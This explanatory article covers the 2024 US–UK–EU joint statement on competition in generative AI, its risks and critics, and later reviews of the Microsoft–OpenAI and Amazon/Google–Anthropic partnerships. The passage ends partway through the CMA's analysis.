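# The 2024 joint statement on competition in generative AI by US, UK and EU authorities

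## How generative AI drew the attention of competition authorities, 2023 to June 2024

The *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024) is a three-page document about how competition could fail in generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Four officials published it on 23 July 2024: Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's competition commissioner; Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); Jonathan Kanter, head of the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ); and Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They named three risks (concentrated control of key inputs, incumbents entrenching their market power, and partnerships that amplify both) and promised to use their existing powers before these became "entrenched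 or irreversible harms". The statement gave them no new powers. It is notable mainly for who signed it and how early, less than two years after generative AI reached the general public. On the day it was published, lawyers at Akin Gump interpreted it in *US, EU and UK Competition Authorities Publish Joint Statement on AI Competition* (2024) as a sign of a more coordinated approach.

All four authorities were working on competition in generative AI before the joint statement. The CMA began in May 2023, and the European Commission and the FTC followed in January 2024. In early June 2024, the press reported that the FTC and the DOJ had agreed which AI companies each would investigate.

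### What an AI product depends on

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many firms can adapt to their own uses. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot assistant both run on foundation models. Because the same model can power a search engine, a coding tool and a customer-service line, whoever controls the best models, or the inputs for building them, could affect competition in many markets.

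Those inputs, together with the models and finished products, make up the AI stack, which FTC staff divided into four layers in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

Chips are the bottom layer. Training a model and running it to answer prompts (inference) both take an enormous number of parallel calculations, which ordinary processors do badly. Developers mostly use graphics processors, which companies such as Nvidia and AMD design and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. makes. They also need software that works with the chips, and software for one make does not always work with another. Nvidia's platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, and by Nvidia's estimate four million developers were using it in May 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips, but customers can only rent time on them through the designer's own cloud.

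Cloud computing is the next layer up. Most AI developers don't own data centres, so they rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Some reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips. The cloud business takes a great deal of capital. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in the last quarter of its 2024 financial year, nearly all of it for cloud and AI.

Data and models form the third layer. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which FTC staff estimated to be roughly as much text as 112 million novels. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected costs to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 and 2026. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, while others keep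 the weights private and sell access to the model.

Applications, the top layer, are what people use. Some are new products, such as ChatGPT. Others are AI features that companies add to existing products and services, such as the AI answers on Google's search page and Copilot in Microsoft's office software. Google is present at every level, from its own chips to the search page, and that kind of reach caused much of the authorities' later concern.

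The concern is market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Authorities have two main sets of tools against its abuse or growth. Merger control lets them review, and if necessary block, deals that change who controls a business. Conduct rules cover anticompetitive behaviour, such as shutting out rivals, whether or not there is a merger. *DOJ and FTC Jurisdictions Overlap, but Conflicts are Infrequent* (2023), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers likely to lessen competition, while the Sherman Act of 1890 covers monopolisation and agreements such as price fixing. Companies must notify the US authorities of certain large mergers in advance and wait, usually 30 days, before closing them.

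AI partnerships are hard to classify under this scheme. A cloud company may invest billions in a model developer, supply its computing power and sell its models without buying it. If control of the developer has not changed, merger control may not apply, and the authority has to rely on conduct rules, which generally apply only after a firm has done something wrong.

### The studies of 2023 and early 2024

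The CMA launched its review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, according to its case page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The initial report, published on 18 September, drew on contact with more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups and academics, and its tone was fairly hopeful. In the accompanying announcement, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the CMA said that foundation models might let a wider range of firms challenge the market leaders. It also warned that in the longer term a handful of firms could use the models to gain or entrench market power, and then charge high prices or fail to offer the best products.

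The CMA proposed seven principles: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. "Access" meant that developers should be able to get chips, data and other inputs without unnecessary restrictions. "Fair dealing" meant, among other things, no anticompetitive bundling, where a firm uses one product to push customers into taking another. Firms did not have to follow the principles, but the CMA said it was ready to intervene.

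The authorities then moved from studying the market in general to examining particular deals. In December 2023 the CMA asked for views on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 9 January 2024 the Commission announced in *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024) that it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might be reviewable under the EU's merger rules. It was also looking into other agreements between large digital firms and AI developers, and had sent requests for information to several large digital companies. The Commission invited comments on competition in generative AI from anyone interested, with a deadline of 11 March. It drew on the responses in a policy brief, which it released that September with *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds*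 (2024).

The FTC went further in one respect by compelling companies to answer its questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it do this for a study, without accusing them of a violation. On 25 January 2024 the FTC announced such orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, after a 3–0 vote of its commissioners. The orders covered three multibillion-dollar partnerships, those of Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The companies had 45 days to hand over the agreements and the reasoning behind them, and to explain what rights the investor had over the developer's governance and product releases. They also had to provide their analyses of the deals' effect on competition and anything they had told other governments about these matters, which would let the FTC see what they were telling the EU and UK authorities.

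By spring 2024 the CMA had become more worried. At a conference in Washington on 11 April, Cardell said that the CMA had been "curious" when it started this work but now had "real concerns", according to the CMA. The CMA's update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), published the same day, gave the reasons. Its staff had mapped more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA identified three risks from these links.

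- A firm that controls chips, cloud capacity, data or expertise could restrict rivals' access. It might do so to hold back a competing model, or to protect an older business, such as search or office software, from a challenger built on a good model.
- A firm that already reaches consumers or businesses through a phone, a search engine or an office suite could install its own AI service in advance, or bundle it in, so that users never really choose. There is a possible feedback loop here: exclusive use of a strong model improves the product, the product brings in more data, and the data improves the next model.
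- Partnerships could strengthen both positions. An incumbent might use an investment to neutralise a young company before anyone can tell whether it would have become a serious rival.

Three months later the four signatories of the joint statement named essentially the same three risks, in the same order.

The CMA had good evidence about the structure of the market, since the partnerships existed and the six firms' positions in other markets were well established. It did not yet have much evidence of harm. Developers had released over 120 new foundation models between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to more than 330. Intel, AMD and the large cloud companies were all releasing or announcing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The CMA itself thought that open-source models remained an important force for competition, and it accepted that a partnership might be essential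 for an independent developer to succeed. Its case concerned possible future harm and rested on the incumbents' ability to steer the new markets and their incentive to do so, since AI also threatened their existing businesses.

The CMA also noted that some partnerships would fall outside merger control, and that the parties might have designed some of these to do so. It promised to step up its use of merger control, partly to find out which arrangements the rules covered. It would worry most where one partner already had power over an input or a route to market, where the models were highly capable, and where one side gained influence over the other's development or deployment of models.

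### Why the United States has two antitrust agencies

Britain's CMA could decide on its own what to examine, but in the US the DOJ and the FTC had to agree first. The DOJ enforces the Sherman and Clayton Acts. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, the 1914 statute that created the agency and prohibits "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has since held that anything that violates the Sherman Act also violates the FTC Act, so both agencies can bring civil cases against much of the same conduct. Only the DOJ can bring criminal charges, and the law bars the FTC from most matters involving banks, airlines and telecommunications carriers.

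To avoid duplicate investigations, the agencies use a procedure called clearance, which the GAO traces in some form to 1938. An agency that wants to investigate a deal or a company's conduct first seeks clearance from the other. If both want the matter, they compare expertise, usually by looking at which of them has worked on the industry in the past seven years. They may also consider resources and whether the industry or technology is new. Disputes that staff cannot settle go to more senior officials, and ultimately to the chair of the FTC and the head of the Antitrust Division.

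Such disputes are rare. From 2000 to 2020 both agencies claimed the same deal in no more than 5.5 per cent of the transactions reported to them in any year, and in less than 1 per cent in four of the five years to 2020. But these figures cover only mergers, most of which are in industries that one agency or the other knows well. The agencies' experience overlaps more in technology. In 2020 they reviewed equal numbers of deals involving internet providers, web portals and data processing, so past expertise did not make it obvious which agency should handle AI.

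The FTC and the DOJ had already divided the largest technology companies between them in 2019. The FTC took Meta (then called Facebook) and Amazon, and the DOJ took Google and Apple. By June 2024 the agencies had sued all four, which makes the 2019 deal an encouraging but limited precedent for anyone who hoped for action on AI. Five years after the split, the companies denied wrongdoing and the cases were still running, as Reuters' *Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI face potential US antitrust probes* noted. Axios' *U.S. to open broad antitrust probe into AI giants* (2024) called the agencies' record of success "spotty".

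### The reported split of June 2024

On 5 June 2024, David McCabe reported in The New York Times that the DOJ and the FTC had struck a deal over the previous week and expected to complete it within days (*U.S. Clears Way for Antitrust Inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI*, 2024). The DOJ would take the lead on Nvidia, and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI. McCabe relied on two people with knowledge of the matter who were not authorised to speak publicly. According to McCabe, an FTC official said that senior people at both agencies had taken part in the final talks.

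Other outlets soon reported the same story. Reuters and Axios each cited one unnamed source, and the Associated Press cited two in *US antitrust enforcers will investigate leading AI companies Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI*. The sources may overlap, so the reports are not necessarily independent, but they agree on which agency would investigate which company. SiliconANGLE's *US regulators reportedly set stage for antitrust probes* (2024) relayed Politico's report that the agencies had negotiated for nearly a year and that AI-related investigations had stalled in the meantime. If so, this clearance was much harder to settle than most.

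The press said less about what the agencies suspected. SiliconANGLE, citing the Times, reported two concerns about Nvidia, both from people in the industry rather than the DOJ. The first was about CUDA, the software Nvidia supplies with its chips. Developers who have built their work around CUDA cannot easily move it to another maker's hardware, which makes it harder for a rival to win them over even with a good chip. The second was about how Nvidia distributes chips among its customers. When chips are scarce, a supplier that decides who gets them first has power over its buyers, and could in principle favour those who buy nothing from its competitors. Nobody had shown publicly that Nvidia did this.

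The concern about Microsoft and OpenAI was their partnership. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in a for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI for what Reuters described as a prospective 49 per cent stake, and it supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models. According to Politico, the FTC would ask whether the two companies had "unfair advantages" in large language models, the foundation models that work with text. The Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was already looking into Microsoft's deal with a smaller developer, Inflection AI.

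Kanter spoke in an interview of acting "with urgency" and examining "monopoly choke points" in AI, according to the law firm Mintz's summary in *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight*.

The Associated Press headline stated that the agencies had decided to investigate, which a clearance deal does not establish. Reuters wrote of "potential" investigations, which is the safer reading. Clearance settles which agency is, in the words of an older Justice Department manual, "the more appropriate one to handle the matter". It is not a formal charge, and it does not prove that the agency has opened an investigation or found a violation. Both agencies declined to comment, and the FTC generally keeps its investigations non-public, so outsiders had no official word in June 2024 on whether a case against Nvidia, or against Microsoft and OpenAI over their partnership, was under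 way.

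## What the July 2024 statement says and what its critics answered

Vestager and colleagues put two things ahead of their list of risks: a reservation about sovereignty and a promise to act early.

The authorities noted that their legal powers differ and that their decisions will remain "sovereign and independent". They still saw a reason to cooperate, because any risks that materialised would probably cross borders. Cardell called AI "a borderless technology" in a press release quoted in TechRepublic's *U.S., UK and EU Make Joint Statement on Fostering AI Competition*. The four made modest commitments to share their understanding of the issues "as appropriate" and use their own powers "where appropriate". Some of this cooperation already existed. A legal commentary on JD Supra mentions a US–EU dialogue on technology competition that began in 2021 and had met as recently as April 2024.

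The promise of early action is bolder. Squire Patton Boggs (2024), a law firm, read it as a shift from punishing conduct after the event to intervening in advance, even where a bad outcome is not yet certain. How early an authority can intervene depends on its laws. The EU has the Digital Markets Act, which places standing obligations on the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". The UK has the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, under which the CMA can give a firm strategic market status and then impose conduct requirements on it. The US Congress had passed nothing similar, so outside merger control the FTC and the DOJ had only existing antitrust rules on conduct with which to act early.

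### How each risk would work

The signatories wrote that the key to judging the risks was how AI business models "drive incentives, and ultimately behaviour". Incentives matter because a firm that could hurt its rivals may have no reason to. A company that sells only chips, for example, usually gains from every extra customer, but its incentives change if it also competes with its customers.

One concern in the statement is concentrated control of key inputs, by which the signatories meant chips, computing power, large amounts of data and technical expertise. If only a handful of suppliers can provide a developer with enough computing power, and switching between them is slow and expensive, each supplier has some freedom over its terms. A supplier that does not compete with the developer may simply charge a lot, while a competitor can sometimes gain more from extra sales of its own product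 than it loses by serving the developer badly.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models that calculation for a dominant firm that sells access to its AI model and also sells applications. Such a firm may profit from shutting out rival applications through its access terms alone, without pricing below cost. A slightly earlier 2026 paper with the same main title describes the methods. The firm can answer a rival's requests more slowly, move them back in the queue or restrict who may use a feature. Outsiders can hardly see any of this, and the firm can attribute it to capacity, safety or abuse prevention.

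For example, a cloud company with its own coding assistant could give a competing assistant's requests low priority at busy times. The competitor's product would feel slow and its customers would gradually leave, but the competitor could not easily prove why.

Incumbents entrench themselves through distribution. When a new AI product threatens an established one, as when a chatbot answers questions people used to type into a search engine, the incumbent builds a comparable feature into the product people already open every day. Most of them then have little reason to look for the new product unless it is clearly better.

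Continued use of a foundation model can widen its developer's lead. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes this with a two-period economic model. In the first period, a company adapts the incumbent developer's foundation model for users. As people use the application, the company learns to adapt that foundation model more cheaply. When a competing foundation model arrives in the second period, switching would waste some of that learning, so the company tends to stay. If the developer and the adapting company merge, they eliminate the licence fee between them, which is a real saving, but the merged firm ties itself to its own foundation model even where a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The "incumbent" is whichever developer came first, so the same effect could protect OpenAI from Google as easily as the reverse.

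Google, for example, can show AI answers to everyone who uses its search page without persuading them to install anything. It had around 90 per cent of web search, according to Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group, in the newsletter that carried McComiskey's *Global Antitrust Enforcers Finally Crack Down on Big Tech’s Dominance* (2024).

A large firm can neutralise a competitor by partnering with it instead of buying it. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra explained how in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (2024), which was written several months before the joint statement, about the authorities' earlier promises. A start-up needs more money and computing power than it can find alone. A large firm supplies both, and in return gets an early view of the start-up's research, early access to the results and perhaps a say in its direction.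 The investor then has a fallback if its own models disappoint. It also knows what a possible rival is planning, and may be able to steer it away from the investor's main business. Caffarra also identified a less obvious harm, which is that the investor may slow its own efforts to catch up, so the market loses competition from both companies.

The signatories accepted that some of these arrangements do no harm. Microsoft's hiring and licensing deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 may be an example of a harmful one. McComiskey regarded it as effectively an acquisition.

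### Fair dealing, interoperability and choice

The signatories then offered three principles. Two of them, fair dealing and choice, carry over by name from the CMA's list of 2023.

- Fair dealing is mainly about firms with market power avoiding tactics that exclude others. Such tactics protect the firm's position and also put off investors, who see less point in funding a challenger.
- Interoperability means that AI products, services and inputs can work with one another. A business could then replace one model or chip without rebuilding everything around it.
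- Choice means that businesses and consumers have real alternatives, and that nothing locks them into the supplier they started with. The signatories put partnerships under this heading as well. They said they would check whether deals between incumbents and newcomers were getting around merger enforcement.

The signatories said they would closely scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security. Some of these claims will be sound, since every connection to an outside product gives attackers another way in. But a firm that wants to keep competitors out also has an incentive to cite security, and it usually knows far more about its own systems than a competition authority does.

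### Creators, algorithms and consumers

The signatories also raise concerns outside the three main risks, including monopsony, the power of a buyer that faces little competition from other buyers. Here the sellers are writers, artists and publishers, whose work developers use to train models. Kanter had described this concern in a speech at Stanford in May 2024 (Kanter, in *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*). Several developers that want the same archive may bid against each other for it, but if only one wants it, the owner takes what that developer offers, and future journalists and artists have less reason to produce work. Kanter added that competition would have to work together with intellectual property law. This condition is important because competition among buyers does not raise the price of work that the law lets them use for free.

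Another concern is collusion by algorithm, which need not involve generative AI. Competing hotels might give their data to the same pricing software and follow its recommendations, so that their prices rise together even though their managers never speak. In March 2024, the FTC and the DOJ had already filed a joint statement of interest in a private lawsuit over hotel room prices. Kanter regarded setting prices jointly with rivals as concerted action, with or without an algorithm. The signatories also mentioned algorithms that discriminate unfairly on price.

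On consumer protection, the signatories warned about firms that deceptively or unfairly use people's data to train models. They added that a firm that trains on its business customers' data could expose commercial secrets, and that consumers should know, where relevant, when a product uses AI. They named the CMA, the DOJ and the FTC, but not the Commission, as having consumer protection authority.

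### What legal force it has

The British government lists the document as "Guidance" on its website, but it gives companies little to comply with. It contains no rule, no market-share or revenue threshold, and no joint case. Mintz's *Top Competition Enforcers in the US, EU, and UK Release Joint Statement* noted that it included no specific enforcement action. Each authority still has to bring its own case under its own law and prove what that law requires.

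The principles do not match those laws very well. WilmerHale's *UK, EU, and US release joint statement on competition in generative AI* pointed out that exclusionary conduct by a firm with substantial market power can be illegal in all three jurisdictions, but that dominant firms have no general duty to deal fairly. Nor do all three recognise a general duty to interoperate. The EU has brought "fairness" into its digital rules, though WilmerHale thought it debatable whether that part of the Digital Markets Act is antitrust law. The signatories did not explain how their principles fit with these laws. They also used mild wording, predicting that the AI ecosystem "will be better off" the more firms deal fairly, without requiring firms to do so. As the commentary on JD Supra observed, they did not specify which markets or firms they had in mind.

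A company therefore cannot break the joint statement. At most it can learn what might attract an investigation.

### Too early, or too weak?

The authorities argued for acting early largely because they regretted earlier inaction. ML Strategies' *FTC Chair Khan* (2024) summarised a March 2024 talk in which Khan said the FTC wanted to learn from the "missed opportunities of Web 2.0", the period when the social media platforms grew. Khan said people in the early 2000s assumed that digital markets moved so fast that any market power problem would correct itself, and that government should get out of the way. By McComiskey's count, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Google and Microsoft went on to acquire more than 900 companies.

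Kanter argued in his Stanford speech that three older cases made room for new firms and new technology: the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies, the break-up of AT&T and the 2001 judgment against Microsoft. These cases are decent evidence that antitrust can help innovation, but weaker evidence for acting early, since in each one the government was attacking an established monopoly. They support stopping an old monopolist from suppressing a new technology, which is closer to the second risk than to the first.

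Critics on the other side thought the authorities were drawing the wrong lesson from Web 2.0. Dirk Auer, director of competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), understood why enforcers felt they had missed their chance then. But he told Al Jazeera in June 2024 that generative AI looked "very, very competitive" and that deals with large technology firms were extremely valuable to start-ups. He also said that slower approvals would slow research. ICLE reproduced his remarks in *Dirk Auer on the DOJ/FTC AI Antitrust Investigation*. It has also argued that too much enforcement could cause the harm it aims to prevent, because OpenAI would have fewer serious competitors if the authorities discouraged Google or Microsoft from adding AI to existing products.

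The day the statement came out, Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded for the organization. He called the concerns "speculative" and the interoperability principle vague (ITIF (2024)), and warned against weakening American firms in a race with China. Khan had already answered that last point in March, arguing that countries that protected national champions fell behind, while US lawsuits against IBM and AT&T led to the personal computer and the telecoms revolution.

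Alden Abbott published the fullest attack two weeks later, in *U.S. Antitrust Enforcers Should Reject AI Interventionism* (Truth on the Market, 2024). Abbott wanted the US agencies to disavow the statement and criticised each of its principles in turn. Abbott argued that "fair dealing" is subjective and that governments could use it to help favoured firms. Compulsory interoperability, in Abbott's view, is costly to supervise, may make collusion easier and reduces investment by letting competitors free-ride on it. Abbott also objected that "choice" means nothing until somebody decides how much is enough, which officials are badly placed to do. The article quotes the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who had found that capable entrants could generally get the funding, chips, cloud services, data and models they needed.

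Some of this criticism is persuasive, since the principles are vague and the signatories cited no proven case of harm. Abbott's complaint that they gave too little weight to AI's benefits is less fair, because the statement opens with those benefits and returns to them when it introduces the risks. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) raised the more general objection again in 2026, warning that policymakers are tempted to "fight the last war", though it accepted that some concerns about large technology firms may be justified.

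Other critics thought vigilance was not enough. Caffarra had made this complaint about similar promises in February 2024. To bring an abuse case in Europe, an authority must first show that a firm has significant market power, which is difficult in a young market, and then that its conduct was illegal. More than a decade of European cases against Google and others had barely changed how these firms behaved. The Digital Markets Act did not offer a quick solution either, because the Commission had not yet designated any cloud service under it. Caffarra wanted companies to disclose all their AI partnerships, and wanted authorities to impose duties such as non-discrimination when a deal turned out to be effectively a merger.

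Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators* describes a more radical plan, which eight groups submitted to the Commission's consultation on generative AI. The groups said power in the sector was already highly concentrated. They wanted Europe to extend its merger rules to cover partnerships and minority stakes, and to presume acquisitions by dominant firms illegal unless the firms could prove otherwise. The joint statement does not propose shifting the burden of proof from the authority to the buyer.

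The authorities and their critics were both guessing which mistake would be harder to undo, acting too late or acting too early. A late case may achieve little if AI markets quickly settle around a few firms and stay that way, while an early case may lock in an official's outdated view of the market if those markets keep changing.

### The figures in late 2026

Nvidia's results bear on the first risk, control of inputs. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8 per cent. It had been 73.4 per cent a year earlier, so competition had not yet forced it down.

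Estimates of Nvidia's market share differ mostly in whether they count Google's and Amazon's own chips as part of the same market. The consultancy Futurum put Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres at 95 per cent and AMD's at about 4.5 per cent, according to Zheng (2026) in *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia at about three-fifths of all AI computing power.

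They belong there if customers can realistically switch, and more of them now can. Google's chips had nearly 100 outside customers by November 2026, including leading AI developers, retailers and universities. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month. Zheng still considered Nvidia's CUDA software a strong defence.

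None of this shows that Nvidia has harmed competition. A company can earn such margins because it makes the best chip during a shortage. An authority would need evidence of how Nvidia treats its customers.

Ownership of computing power bears on the first two risks, since the biggest owners are largely the same firms that control distribution. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data do not cover every chip, but the increase supports those who were worried about these risks. But the five firms compete with each other, and Epoch AI found that Google, the largest owner, reached that position mainly with chips it designed itself.

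Abbott expected the statement to reduce investment in AI "at the margin", yet by 2026 AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. A large deterrent effect therefore looks unlikely, though a small one would not be visible in a boom of that size. The scale of spending also supports the authorities' case, because few newcomers can match it. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which fits Barnett's finding that good entrants get what they need. Their growth also fits the third risk, because both had large cloud companies as partners.

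The sceptics' case is strongest on the models themselves. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could, with intense competition among less capable models. *The Inference Bottleneck*, a formal analysis, acknowledges that three major providers were still selling model access to businesses by April 2026, although its own calculations assume a single dominant one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes much further, arguing that models have become a commodity, so no winner can take the whole market. A market with three large sellers is not the monopoly that many people feared, but it is still some way short of a commodity market.

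Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The closer these models come to the best private ones, the less a private developer can gain by refusing access or raising its price, because customers can use an open-weight model instead. But even a customer who downloads a model for free has to buy chips to run it or rent them from a cloud company. Caffarra had made a similar point about applications, where any number of start-ups can compete fiercely without reducing their suppliers' power.

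Market figures are much less useful for assessing the third risk. An investor can curb a rival's ambitions without any change in market share, so the evidence has to come from the terms of particular deals and how the investor used them.

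## How AI partnerships fared under review, from July 2024

An investor's influence over an AI developer depends on contracts that the companies mostly keep private. The FTC used its 6(b) powers to obtain some of them in 2024. On 17 January 2025 it published a staff report on five companies and three partnerships, based on evidence from the companies up to September 2024. To protect commercial secrets, FTC staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a particular term, so readers can't always tell which company they meant.

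The approximate size of the deals was already public, from press reports and company announcements:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported commitment to buy the investor's cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

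### What the investors got

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each received a financial interest in their partner and a share of its revenue. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports. Microsoft was entitled to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Some of the companies' internal documents discussed the possibility of the cloud company one day buying its partner outright.

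Consultation rights varied more. At least one investor could advise its partner's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. The agreements also included exclusivity and "parity" clauses. One clause effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it through the investor's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers. Such a clause gives customers little reason to buy directly from the developer.

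Several investors could also use their partner's core technology, and some had the right to test or sell it. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Engineers from one company worked inside the other, an arrangement one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.

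The deals also gave the developers discounted computing power, engineering support and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Some discounts were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, though FTC staff could not compare them with discounts that other large customers had negotiated privately.

### Money that comes back as cloud fees

FTC staff called the cloud commitments "circular spending" because a large part of each investment returned to the investor as payment for computing.

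In an invented example, a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which pays $3 billion of it back in cloud fees. Providing those services costs the cloud company $1.8 billion. It has spent $5.8 billion in total and received $3 billion, so its net outlay is $2.8 billion for a stake that nominally cost $4 billion. It can also report an extra $3 billion in cloud revenue. An investment fund with no cloud business would have paid the full $4 billion for the same stake.

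This saving depends on spare capacity, however. If the cloud company could have rented the same servers to somebody else for $3 billion, it gave up that income, and the stake cost it $4 billion. Servers with AI chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, so the actual saving was probably smaller than in the simple calculation.

One of the companies had said publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate decisions by separate teams. The internal documents suggest that several respondents saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Another noted that building capacity for its partner carried little risk, since it could resell the capacity or use it if the partner ran out of money.

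### What the FTC staff would watch, and Ferguson's dissent

FTC staff identified three areas to watch. The first was access to computing power and skilled people. An investor might limit the computing power it sells to its partner's rivals, and the partnerships might also concentrate scarce engineers in a few firms. Shortages could hurt other developers even if the partners did not intend it. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing.

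The second area was the difficulty of switching cloud providers. Cloud commitments and exclusivity clauses tie a developer to its investor, and moving is also technically hard. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

The third concern was the cloud companies' access to their partners' sensitive information. All three companies make their own AI models, so they could use what they learn from a partner to compete with it. They also host other developers' models on their cloud platforms and can see which ones customers use.

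The staff presented these as possibilities. They wrote that the report was "not a formal legal or economic analysis" and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They would have needed evidence from companies outside the study to judge the effect on competition.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became FTC chair three days later, thought the staff should have only described the deals. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) explained that he voted to publish the report because Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he objected to the section on implications and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and the staff had said that effects on competition were beyond its scope. Melissa Holyoak,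 the other Republican commissioner, joined the statement.

Ferguson was right that the study could not show harm. But parts of the disputed section report what the companies had written, which is evidence of their motives and not just staff speculation. Ferguson also shared the underlying worry. He said AI might be the most significant challenge to the large technology firms since they became dominant, and he wanted the FTC to make sure they did not control AI innovators to weaken that challenge.

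### Why the CMA could not review Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had gained enough control over OpenAI to create a merger under UK law. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not, and published its reasons in April in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

UK law recognises three levels of control. A firm with material influence can affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. A firm with de facto control can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes. Legal control means a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal when a firm first reaches one of these levels, and again if it moves to a higher one, provided the target's UK turnover or the two firms' combined share of supply is large enough.

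The CMA believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, with its first investment of $1 billion. It did not review the deal then, because the industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time the partnership had become important, it was too late to review that step, because the CMA generally has four months from a merger, or from when the material facts about it become public, if that is later. It also decided not to investigate when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, because it thought Microsoft's level of control had stayed the same.

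Microsoft accepted during the review that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The admission did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA could no longer act on the 2019 deal. As a result, the CMA could claim jurisdiction only by showing that Microsoft's influence had later increased to de facto control.

The CMA suspected such a move because of what happened in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, then offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. Altman returned to run OpenAI on 21 November, and most of the board soon left. The question was whether Microsoft had, in effect, chosen who ran the company.

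The CMA reviewed internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events around Altman's dismissal and return but had not driven them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but a large majority of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign.

The CMA then considered the partnership as a whole, under three headings.

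- On investment and governance, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no right to appoint a director. In practice it had used its position as main funder to exert "considerable influence". By January 2025 that influence had limits, because OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in a funding round that brought in other large investors and had enlarged its board to ten. Microsoft had also given up its right to a non-voting observer on the board in July 2024, a step that Reuters described as an attempt to stave off antitrust scrutiny.
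- On computing power, Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, and the CMA thought this allowed it to exert significant pressure. In January 2025 the companies loosened the arrangement. Microsoft now had only a right of first refusal over new capacity, though it remained the exclusive supplier for the API, the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models in their own software.
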